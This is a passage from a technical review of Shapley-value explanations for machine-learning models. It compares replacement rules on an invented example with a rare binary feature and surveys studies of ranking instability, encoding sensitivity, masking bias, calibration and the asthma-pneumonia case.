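Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real data set of 442 patients with diabetes. They trained a lasso on ten features to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The lasso used only three of them (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional replacement gave non-zero attributions to the unused features too. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

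They also showed that when data are sparse, conditional replacement can give credit to features the model ignores. Its most direct form keeps only the training records that match the known values and averages their predictions. If every value in a record is unique in the training data, fixing any one feature leaves only that record. The first feature fixed therefore gets the whole difference from the average prediction, and the others get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets equal credit, whatever the model does. In one of their examples, the model returns the square of y and ignores x. For a very rare record with x=5 and y=5, the prediction is 25 and the average is about 2.5, so each feature gets half the difference, about 11.25.

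In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements would make all ten attributions identical. Sundararajan and Najmi tried to reduce this sensitivity by also accepting patients whose values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the record's. The two settings gave different attributions, and there was no clear way to choose between them.

A single binary feature is unique in this sense only if exactly one record has it, but the number of matching records falls quickly as features are combined. Of the 40 records with B, an average of 20 would match on another, unrelated feature present in half the records. After five such features, only one or two would remain, compared with about 16 for a common feature present in 500 records. Conditional replacement therefore runs out of matching records soonest for the rare features whose direction is already the least certain.

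More elaborate methods fill the gaps with assumptions. Aas and colleagues extended the SHAP software with several ways to estimate the conditional distribution, which they acknowledge is seldom known. Frye and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs. Yeh and colleagues proved that when this second model fits the training data as well as possible, it gives exactly the matching-records average. A flexible second model can therefore have the same equal-credit problem, while a more restricted one will smooth over it in ways that are hard to check.

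Conditional replacement can give credit to a feature the model does not use, and this is sometimes useful. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not race, and the two are closely related. A regulator may want to know that race predicts the model's decisions, but marginal replacement would give race a credit of exactly zero. Yeh and colleagues note that researchers have described this property of conditional replacement both as an advantage and as a defect.

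### Setting an input as an intervention on the model

Janzing and colleagues defended marginal replacement using Judea Pearl's theory of causality, which distinguishes observing a value from setting it. People who carry umbrellas are more likely to be out in the rain, but handing someone an umbrella does not change the weather. Pearl writes "do" for setting a value.

The argument treats the model as a small causal system of its own. A patient's real characteristics determine the numbers in the record, and those numbers determine the output. An analyst who types a different value into one input changes the output but leaves the patient, and all the other inputs, as they were. The other inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution:

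$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here S is the set of inputs that the analyst fixes, and the bar marks the remaining inputs. The right-hand side is marginal replacement. The argument assumes only that the inputs cause the output, and it doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other in the world. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the SHAP software correctly uses marginal replacement, but that the theory presented with it is wrong to treat this as an approximation to conditional replacement.

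*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) extended the argument into a criticism of conditional replacement. With two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of two values that assume opposite causal directions. If B causes A, B should come first and get credit for everything that follows from it, which is +11.4 points for the running record. If A causes B, B should come second and get −8.7 points. The average is +1.4. Rozenfeld calls this approach fundamentally unsound because it treats every correlation as causation in both directions.

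That is a fair objection to reading the result causally. But Aas and colleagues defined v(S) as the best guess from partial knowledge, and having B is evidence of A whichever one causes the other. The objection is strongest against the average itself, because neither causal account gives a value near +1.4.

The usual objection to Janzing and colleagues is that a well-defined intervention can still evaluate the model on inputs unlike its training data. Rozenfeld accepts that marginal replacement can suffer from sparse data and poor extrapolation, but regards these as practical problems that analysts can at least partly fix. But if B only ever occurs with A, more data cannot determine c, and the sign of B's marginal value depends on c. That value would still describe the model correctly, but it would partly reflect arbitrary behavior that affects no real prediction.

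Experiments have not settled the dispute because each side measured success by its own definition. Janzing and colleagues compared both rules on linear models, using simulated data and a data set of smartphone measurements, and found that marginal replacement came closer to the correct attribution. They defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Marginal replacement gives this value for any linear model, as in the formula b(x−p), so its only error could come from estimation. Aas and colleagues reported that their method was more accurate than SHAP's, but the "true" values they used for comparison were conditional.

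### Weighting predictions by how common the records are

Several methods try to keep the idea of an intervention without relying on predictions for unrealistic records. Yeh and colleagues multiply each prediction by the probability of the record that produced it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

The features outside S take their values from a reference record x′. This has been proved to be the only definition that meets a set of conditions considered desirable, one of which is that changes to the model where data are scarce should have little effect. In the census experiment, the attribution for sex hardly changed after the manipulation.

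The method assumes that the analyst can estimate the probability of a record and has a sensible reference record. Yeh and colleagues estimated the probabilities by training a classifier to tell real records from artificial ones. On a set of images, training the classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the second model that Frye and colleagues' method needs.

The weighting works badly for a rare feature. With A=0 and B=0 as the reference, the four values of v are 0.07 with no known features, 0.104 with A, 0 with B and 0.012 with both. The empty cell has a probability of zero, so c drops out, and B's Shapley value is

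$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0 - 0.07) + (0.012 - 0.104)\big] = -0.081$$

The negative sign matches the toggle effect only by coincidence. If the model predicted 100% for records with both features, B's value would still be −0.067, because such records make up only 4% of the data. The two attributions add up to −0.058, although the prediction rises from 10% for the reference record to 30% for the record being explained.

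Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) criticise the method in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* because it explains the product of prediction and probability, not the prediction itself. They construct a model that uses only one of two features, and data in which the product depends only on the other. With random reference records, the method gives the feature that the model uses an attribution of zero in every record.

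### Leaving out unrealistic records

Taufiq and colleagues instead draw replacement values as marginal replacement does, discard any altered record that falls outside a chosen region of realistic data, and average over the rest. The analyst needs a classifier to decide which records belong to the region, but does not have to estimate how every set of features depends on every other.

In the invented data, the natural region consists of the three combinations that occur. When only B is known, the method discards the 70% of draws with A=0, which leaves a prediction of 0.30. B's Shapley value is then

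$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.186) + (0.30 - 0.396)\big] = +0.009$$

Marginal replacement gives the same value for the tree that splits on B first (c = 0.30). Discarding the empty cell has the same effect as assuming that the model would predict 30% there. The result no longer depends on the model's extrapolation, but it still contains an assumption about the missing combination.

The method can also give credit to features the model ignores. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero credit if the boundaries of the region do not depend on that feature. An empty cell makes the boundaries depend on B, because B=1 is allowed only with A=1. For the tree that cannot split on B, the restricted method gives B +10 points, as conditional replacement does.

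Taufiq and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and measured how often each method ranked the feature the model ignored above the one it used. Across 500 records, this never happened with marginal replacement. It happened in 4% of records with the restricted method, about 20% with a version of Yeh and colleagues' weighting, and over 30% with conditional replacement. When they changed the model only outside the realistic region, marginal replacement ranked the wrong feature first in more than half the records, and the restricted method did so in about 10%.

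They obtained a similar result with records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a classifier that used only race on realistic records but unrelated columns on other records. The restricted method usually ranked race first and never ranked an unrelated column first. The test favoured the method because the researchers used the same region to decide where to alter the classifier and which records the method would discard. An analyst who does not know where a model behaves oddly cannot be sure that the chosen region excludes those places.

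The region is hardest to choose when features are rare. An analyst who keeps the most common combinations until they cover 95% of the data would leave out every record with B, since the two combinations without B already cover 96%. The method can explain only records inside the region, so it could not explain those records. Taufiq and colleagues also acknowledge that the results reflect causal effects less accurately when the region is sparse.

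### Using knowledge of what causes what

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps Pearl's idea of an intervention but applies it to the world instead of the model's inputs. If the analyst sets a feature, its effects change too, while its causes stay the same. The table shows the results for the running record under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Average prediction with A set | Average prediction with B set | Shapley value of B |
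|---|---|---|---|
| B causes A | 0.396 | 0.300 | +0.009 |
| A causes B | 0.387 | 0.09 + 0.7c | 0.35c − 0.091 |
| Something else causes both | 0.396 | 0.09 + 0.7c | 0.35c − 0.096 |

If B is a mutation that always causes disease A, setting B also causes A, so we don't need c, the result for people with B but not A. If B is a drug that doctors give only to patients with A, setting B means giving the drug to people whether or not they have the disease. Under the causal assumption, the right question is what happens when we do this, but we can't work out c from that assumption.

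Even for the mutation, the explanation depends on c again if the analyst splits each value into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other features, as Heskes and colleagues do. B's direct effect is 0.35c − 0.096, the same as its marginal Shapley value, and its indirect effect through A is 0.105 − 0.35c. The two sum to 0.009, which does not depend on c.

Replacement that respects correlations can, by design, credit a feature that the model does not use. In one example, a model predicts bicycle hire from temperature and ignores the season. For two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter, marginal replacement, which ignores correlations, gives the same explanation. Heskes and colleagues object that 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, and that people take this into account when explaining an event. Their method gives the season part of the credit because the season affects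 the temperature.

Its main drawback is that it requires causal knowledge. Heskes and colleagues need only a partial ordering of the features from the analyst, but data alone cannot provide one. In their examples, four causal structures with identical feature distributions led to different explanations.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to infer the structure from data. It starts by linking every pair of features, then removes a link if a statistical test detects no dependence between the two features once certain other features are known. These tests are weak when a feature is rare. If only two records had B, both would have A 9% of the time even if the features were independent, so a test at the usual 5% level would not detect a link and the method would treat them as independent. With 40 such records, the test would easily detect the link, but the method could not determine which feature causes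 the other from these two alone.

Another option is to restrict the order in which features enter the calculation, so that causes always come before their effects. With conditional replacement, this gives B either the +11.4 or the −8.7 points of Rozenfeld's two accounts, instead of their average. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that the restriction makes no difference under marginal replacement. That is true if the features' effects are additive, but not in general. Heskes and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent features and a model that returns 1 when exactly one of them is present. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets ¼, but with a fixed order the first gets zero and the second gets ½.

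### Work from 2026 and current software

*RelShap* (2026) deals with features that completely determine another feature, as a city determines its country. Once the city is known, the method fills in the correct country. In a linear model, this transfers half of the country's usual attribution to the city. When only the country is known, however, the worked example still draws the city from all records, so it could pair Tokyo with France. A and B only partly fit this scheme, because having B determines A but lacking B does not. Applying the rule to records with B gives +0.9 points, the same as leaving out the empty cell.

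Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, raise an objection that applies to both marginal and conditional replacement. In one of their models, the output is 1 whenever the first of two binary features is present. Without it, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second feature. For a record with both features, the first guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is zero and the second feature's is 0.25. Because the features are independent, both replacement rules give these same values.

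One proposal is to set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. For the record in our running example, A and B would get ½ each unless c is 0.30, in which case B would get all the credit. A version that checks only the training records gives B all the credit for any value of c. Neither version can give a feature negative credit, so the method cannot show whether B raises or lowers the prediction.

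For decision trees, SHAP's software offers both marginal replacement, the default in recent releases, and an older "path-dependent" method, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The older method follows the matching branch when a split uses a known feature, and averages the branches when the feature is unknown, weighting each by its number of training records. The result therefore depends on the shape of the tree. B gets −5.6 points in the tree that splits on A first and +0.9 in the tree that splits on B first, although both trees make the same predictions for all the training records. An analyst comparing results from different versions of the software should therefore check which method produced each result.

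The same paper develops statistical inference for a conditional Shapley measure of a feature's importance across a whole data set. It notes that two existing packages for such measures provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees. An interval for overall importance would still not show how uncertain B's direction is in one record.

Ease of use may favour the simplest rule. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant of marginal replacement as the clearest. It draws each missing feature separately, ignoring even the correlations among the missing features. In the invented data, this puts 2.8% of the draws in the empty cell before any feature is known. The starting average prediction becomes 0.186 + 0.028c, so this variant depends on c from the first step.

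### Which question each choice answers

The table compares the results for the record with A=1 and B=1. Each method measures something different, and the table includes the toggle effect because it needs neither replacement rule.

| Question | Method | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the output if only this record's B changes? | Toggle effect | −0.100 |
| How does setting the input B move the output away from the average? | Marginal replacement | 0.35c − 0.096 |
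| How does learning that the record has B change the best guess of its prediction? | Conditional replacement | +0.014 |
| How does setting B move the output if only observed combinations count? | Restricted region | +0.009 |
| How would changing B in the world change the prediction, including through A? | Causal Shapley value | +0.009 if B causes A, 0.35c − 0.091 if A causes B |

Yeh and colleagues' weighting is missing because its result, −0.081, does not measure a change in the prediction.

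A developer testing what the software does with its inputs needs marginal replacement or the toggle effect. Marginal replacement is safe here if the model's predictions for feature combinations missing from the training data matter, for example because a data error could produce them. An auditor looking for features that predict a model's decisions, including features the model does not use, needs conditional replacement. A doctor deciding whether to stop a drug needs causal knowledge, which neither replacement rule provides.

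Averaging over orders is a disadvantage for someone who only wants to know whether B raises or lowers the prediction. Under conditional replacement, B contributes +11.4 points when nothing else is known and −8.7 points when A is known. Both figures are easy to interpret, and an analyst can report them separately instead of averaging them to +1.4.

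## Tests on real data: retraining, re-encoding and masking

In real data, unlike in simulations, the correct explanation isn't known. Researchers can still change one detail, such as the random seed or how a feature is coded, and see whether the explanation changes. If it does, the explanation depended on a choice that its reader probably never noticed, though the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

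### Retraining with a different random seed

Training usually involves chance. For example, software that builds boosted trees may draw a random 80% of the records for each tree, with the draw determined by a number called the seed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 boosted-tree models on data from 569 breast tumour samples with 30 measurements each. They ranked the measurements by mean absolute SHAP value and calculated a flip rate, which is how often retraining changes the order of two measurements. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area", two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98, the flip rate was 48%, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

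Some of the variation came from the test records, because each seed also split the data differently. With different splits, 162 of the 435 pairs of measurements had a flip rate above 10%. When the researchers kept the training and test records fixed and changed only the seed, the number fell to 102.

Correlation alone did not make a ranking unstable. Two other breast cancer measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one was clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable ranking, although one pair's correlation was 0.86.

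The number of unstable pairs depended on the explanation method. On the breast cancer data, 41% of pairs were unstable with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. Almost all the pairs that were unstable with SHAP were also unstable with permutation importance, which suggests that the instability came mainly from the data and the retrained models.

With 20 neural networks, 380 of the 435 pairs were unstable. When Caraker and colleagues instead explained a single network 20 times, with a different background sample of 50 rows each time, only 47 pairs were unstable, so the background sample mattered much less than retraining in this case. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares occlusion and three other methods across models of nearly equal accuracy. Changing only the initial weights often produced markedly different attributions there too.

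Models that make the same predictions can also have different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates this case by applying SHAP to different types of model whose predictions match. The four models of the invented data are a small example, because they make the same predictions on every training record but the sign of B's Shapley value differs between them.

### The impossibility proof

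Caraker and colleagues proved that some of this instability is unavoidable. They consider three properties that a user might want from a ranking of features:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

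The proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, at least one possible model gives more importance to the first and at least one gives more to the second. This assumption is called the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two features higher, say the first. Stability requires it to keep that order for every model, including one that gives the second feature more importance. But a faithful ranking would put the second feature higher for that model, so no ranking can have all three properties.

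The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when two features are interchangeable in the data and a random training procedure has no built-in preference for either. Each order of the two features then has a probability of one half. This problem remains even with unlimited data, unlike variance inflation, which matters less as the sample grows.

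Fixing the seed hides the instability. When the researchers turned off random sampling, all 50 boosted-tree models gave the same ranking. But when they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the records, 45 pairs were unstable. A company that retrains its model on new data every month could see similar instability.

### How common unstable rankings are

To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets from a benchmark collection and the scikit-learn library. For each, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds and calculated mean absolute SHAP values on a fixed set of up to 500 records. They examined only pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They classed a pair as unstable if at least three of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority, and they counted each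 data set that had at least one unstable pair.

Of the 77 data sets, 71 had a pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, and 52 (68%) had an unstable pair. Unstable pairs appeared in 35% of data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more. Part of this difference arises because data sets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for a data set to count.

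Caraker and colleagues call 68% conservative because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. If 10% of all possible models would reverse a pair's order, a sample of 20 would flag it only 32% of the time. If 15% would, the chance is 60%. But the survey can also flag pairs below the 10% threshold. A pair that only 5% of models would reverse still has a 7.5% chance of being flagged. A data set with 50 such pairs would have a 98% chance of containing at least one flagged pair, if the pairs were independent. The true share of data sets could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

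The survey would also have missed A and B, because their correlation of 0.31 is below the 0.5 threshold. The 68% figure is weak evidence about rare binary features.

An experiment on word counts comes closer, because most words are absent from most documents. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on newsgroup posts, using up to 1,000 words as features and giving more weight to words that occur in few documents. Only two pairs of words had an overall flip rate above 10%. The least stable pair was "eternal" and "hell", with a correlation of 0.37 and a flip rate of 18.6%. Yet the top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of individual documents, and the top three words were unstable in 91%. The ranking over all documents can therefore be stable even when explanations of single documents change with the seed.

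They found a similar problem in simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

Class imbalance also made rankings less stable. In simulated data, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when positive and negative outcomes were equally common, 19 when there were three negatives for every positive, and all 20 when there were five. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a small class constrains the model less, so more models can fit almost equally well. A rare feature might have a similar effect because few records show what it does, but this experiment varied only the balance of outcomes.

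These results cover only changes in rank, because the study ranks features by absolute SHAP values, which have no sign, and does not measure whether any feature's direction changed. But retraining can change a feature's direction. If the seed determines whether a tree trained on the invented data splits first on A or on B, B's Shapley value for a record with both features is either −6.1 or +0.9 points.

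### Averaging over 25 models

Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains several models with different seeds and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. It lists features as tied when their importance doesn't clearly differ. The company can keep using its original model, because the extra models are used only for the explanation.

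The number of models needed depends on how close two features are in importance. Let Δ be the average difference between them and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. For a flip rate of 5%, the required number of models is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the difference is half the standard deviation, 11 models are enough, and the recommended 25 are enough for differences down to about a third. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

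Averaging models worked less well for the two measures of cell size in the breast cancer data. Their flip rate was 45% with either one model or an average of ten, and 30% with an average of 25. It fell to zero with 50, but probably only because the researchers had trained just 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. The formula requires about 120 models for this pair, and implies a flip rate of about 14% with 50.

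Averaging absolute values does not make an attribution's direction stable. If a feature's attribution is +5 points for every record in half of the models and −5 points in the other half, its mean absolute attribution is 5 points in every model, so the ranking would look stable. An analyst interested in direction has to compare the signed values for individual records.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they all learned from the same few records. If 25 models reproduce the shares in the invented data, all 25 will give B a toggle effect of −10 points, but the standard error is still 7.9 points because only 40 records have B. Training each model on a new sample of 1,000 records, drawn with replacement, would reveal some of this uncertainty, as B's toggle effect would be positive in about 10% of the models.

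The average may not match any single model. Averaging the two trees gives B a Shapley value of −2.6 points, while the tree in use might give +0.9. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that explaining one model is a different goal from explaining what a type of model tends to learn. A rejected applicant may reasonably want to know about the model that made the decision.

### Changing how a feature is encoded

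Analysts also decide how to represent each feature, for example by recording age in years or in ten-year groups. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested such choices on US census records from Virginia. One model predicted which of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000, and another predicted which of 25,524 people had public health insurance.

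In the first set of tests, they retrained the model after each change. Grouping age into five or ten ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. When age had been the most important feature, it frequently dropped three to five places. Finer groups generally made age more important, as one would expect, because they preserve more information.

In the second set, they kept the model fixed and changed only the ages they gave to the explanation software. For one person, they replaced the exact age with the median of one of 12 equal ranges. The size of age's attribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth.

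A company could exploit this to hide its use of age. Hwang and colleagues wrote a program to find the age ranges that made age look least important, then checked how many explanations still added up to the model's original decision. On the income data, 88.6% did with two age groups and 94.6% with seven. An auditor who compared the explanations with the decisions would find a mismatch in only 5–11% of cases. Merging racial categories was even harder to detect. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people in one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero, and about 98% of the explanations still matched the decision.

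These results also concern importance, not direction. However, Hwang and colleagues point out that encoding can make a yes/no feature look odd. Software often splits such a feature into two columns, such as "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation may then give high importance to the first column being 0 and low importance to the second being 1, although both mean that the person does not smoke.

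The signs can be just as arbitrary. Suppose an analyst encodes B in this way and fits an additive model. The training data determine only the difference between the two coefficients, which must be −10 points. If the coefficients are −5 and +5, a record with B gets −4.8 points from each column. If they are +10 and +20, the same record gets +9.6 points from "B = yes" and −19.2 from "B = no". The total is −9.6 points either way, so the analyst should add the two columns' contributions before interpreting the sign. Hwang and colleagues do this when they measure the total effect of race.

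The encoding of A can even reverse the sign of B. Since every record with B also has A, an analyst could replace the column "A" with "A without B" and leave the column for B unchanged. A hospital makes this kind of choice when it decides whether to record "diabetes" or "diabetes without complications" alongside "diabetes with complications". The table shows the result in an additive model for a record with both features.

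| | Columns "A" and "B" | Columns "A without B" and "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 30% | 30% |
| Coefficient of B | −10 points | +20 points |
| Shapley value of B | −9.6 points | +19.2 points |
| Shapley value of the other column | +21.0 points | −7.8 points |
| Sum of the two | +11.4 points | +11.4 points |

In the first encoding, switching B off leaves a record with A alone, for which the model predicts 40%. In the second, it leaves a record with neither feature, for which the model predicts 10%. Both explanations are correct, and the models make the same predictions for all 1,000 training records. Someone who sees only the label "B" and its sign can't tell which comparison the explanation is based on.

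### Masking words and image regions

Tables offer a natural value for an absent feature, but words and parts of images don't, so explanation software has to put something in their place. In 2021, Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the results then depend partly on chance factors in training.

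They give the example of a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with a special marker for hidden text and measures the change in the prediction. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's prediction for the marker. No training example contained the marker, so the model's prediction for it depends largely on the model's initial weights and settings. This prediction plays the same role as the one for the empty cell in the invented data.

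Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words from a text. They trained ten copies each of two language models on two data sets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and used the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered texts were. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the marker or made the model ignore them. Replacing the words with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the marker.

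Averaging over plausible words from another language model, which resembles conditional replacement, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. A plausible word can change the meaning of a sentence and therefore the model's answer, so this gap does not prove that the texts were less familiar to the model.

Training on incomplete texts helped much more than choosing a better replacement. The researchers trained the model on two versions of each text, one complete and one with many words removed. This improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and reduced accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average.

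Training on incomplete texts also changed the apparent quality of the explanations. In a data set of questions about short passages, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered an ordinary model's confidence by an average of 52 points, compared with 36 points for models trained on incomplete texts. Some of the 52-point drop may have come from the strangeness of the altered texts rather than the loss of important words. But training on incomplete texts produces a different model, so its explanations cannot show which words mattered to the original one.

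### When masking favours one answer

Masking can also push predictions consistently in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the model's answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Researchers call such a shift missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class for complete and masked inputs.

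This bias can reverse the direction of an attribution. Suppose part of a scan is evidence against a tumour, so removing it should raise the predicted probability by 3 points. If blacking out any part of the scan also lowers the probability by 10 points, the prediction falls by 7 points. The explanation will then show that part as evidence for a tumour.

Sridhar and colleagues tested eight medical data sets containing images, text or tables. Their correction, MCal, leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts its output scores z:

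$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input is as close as possible to the original prediction for the complete input. For the best results, they fit a separate correction for each fraction of features masked.

The measure of bias is zero when masking does not change how often the model predicts each class. MCal reduced it from 0.170 to 0.009 on one image data set and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one tabular data set. Marking values as missing, an alternative that boosted-tree software supports, increased the bias on two of the three tabular data sets.

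A low score shows only that the model predicts each class about as often as before, not that its individual predictions are right. MCal's target is the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour itself, which would leave no basis for a confident prediction of "tumour".

### Calibrating a model for altered inputs

Decker and colleagues, whose theorem on calibration error came up earlier, use the true outcomes to correct the predictions instead. Their method, ReCalX, extends a standard technique called temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, the result is

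$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A T above 1 moves predictions towards 50%, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. ReCalX sets T according to the share of features the explanation has replaced, usually grouped into ten levels.

The separate levels matter because models were often worse calibrated when more features were missing. For one neural network trained on electricity data, the largest calibration error was 0.153. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only to complete records, increased it to 0.166, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.016. Across eight combinations of network and table, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 7% to 92%.

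To test whether this improved the explanations, Decker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the model. On the electricity data, removing the original ranking's top three features increased the model's loss by 24%, while removing the recalibrated ranking's top three increased it by 33%. The recalibrated ranking was therefore better at finding features that mattered for prediction, but the test does not show whether the directions were right.

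The experiments on tables replace missing features with their average value, which is awkward for binary features. The average of the binary feature B is 0.04, a value that no record has. A decision tree will normally treat 0.04 as if B were absent, but a neural network may respond to it in ways that the training data do not determine.

Calibration also changes what an explanation measures. Suppose an analyst explains the logistic model of the invented data by replacing missing features with zeros. B's Shapley value for the record with A=1 and B=1 is then −6.7 points. Perfect calibration would change the predictions for incomplete records to the actual shares of positive outcomes. Conditional replacement uses the same values here, so B's Shapley value would become the +1.4 points calculated earlier.

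ReCalX would fall short of +1.4 points because it uses the same T whenever half of the features are missing. It therefore applies the same correction to A=1 and B=0, which occurs in 260 training records, as to A=0 and B=1, which occurs in none.

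## Cases and reader studies: what people make of an implausible direction

Retraining or recalibrating a model can change an explanation, but a reader still has to decide what an unexpected direction means. The best-known example concerns asthma and pneumonia.

### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death, although doctors consider pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk.

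The accepted explanation is that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The accepted explanation came from medical judgement. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the doctors thought about the rule and said it was "probably" a true pattern. The 2015 paper does not compare the care that patients with and without asthma received.

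A logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers assumed that their neural networks, the most accurate models, had learned it too. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but rejected them because they could not see what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

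Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% had died. The model adds up a curve for each of 46 features, plus ten interactions between pairs of features. A yes/no feature's curve has only two points, and if none of the interactions involves that feature, the difference between them is the toggle effect in log-odds. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients also received earlier or more intensive care, but say this needs investigation.

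Testing on 4,352 held-out patients did not reveal the problem. The new model was better than the four alternatives at ranking patients who died above those who survived. These patients had presumably received the same kind of care, so the asthma pattern helped to predict their outcomes too.

### A true pattern that is unsafe to act on

The invented data can show how acting on a true pattern does harm. Suppose that a positive outcome is death, and that doctors gave intensive care to all 40 patients with both features but to none of the 260 with A alone. The model predicts 30% for the first group and 40% for the second. B might really raise the risk by 15 points while intensive care lowers it by 25:

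$$\underbrace{-10}_{\text{toggle effect of B}} = \underbrace{+15}_{\text{B itself}} + \underbrace{(-25)}_{\text{intensive care}}$$

Many other pairs of numbers would fit equally well, because no patient has B without intensive care. The toggle effect holds A fixed but cannot hold care fixed, because care is not one of the model's inputs.

Suppose a hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 35%. It would send patients with B home, where their risk would be 55%. The prediction of 30% was correct only while nobody used it to decide who gets care. Caruana (2022) therefore considers the original pneumonia model good for a health insurer, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

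Caruana and colleagues discuss several repairs, but none recovers the 55%. Deleting B and retraining would raise the prediction for these 40 patients to 38.7%, and setting B's effect to zero would raise it to 40%. Either prediction would get them admitted but is still too low. Relabelling all 40 as deaths would raise the prediction to 100% and, as Caruana and colleagues point out, would confuse care with death. An expert can write a positive effect into the model by hand, but would have to get its size from outside the data. Measuring it directly would mean withholding care from patients with asthma, which would be unethical.

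The pneumonia records also contained a gap like the empty cell. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Replacing a high heart rate with 80, a healthy value, would therefore make the model extrapolate.

### Words with an unexpected direction

Readers may lack the knowledge to recognise a true pattern. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested whether extra information helps. They distinguish two reasons a predictive feature can look wrong. Its direction may be an accident of sparse training data, as when B's sign depends on a few records, or it may reflect a real pattern that is not obvious. In reviews of car products, for example, "fit" predicts a negative review because customers mention fit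 mainly when a part did not fit. "Problems" predicts a positive review because of phrases such as "no more problems".

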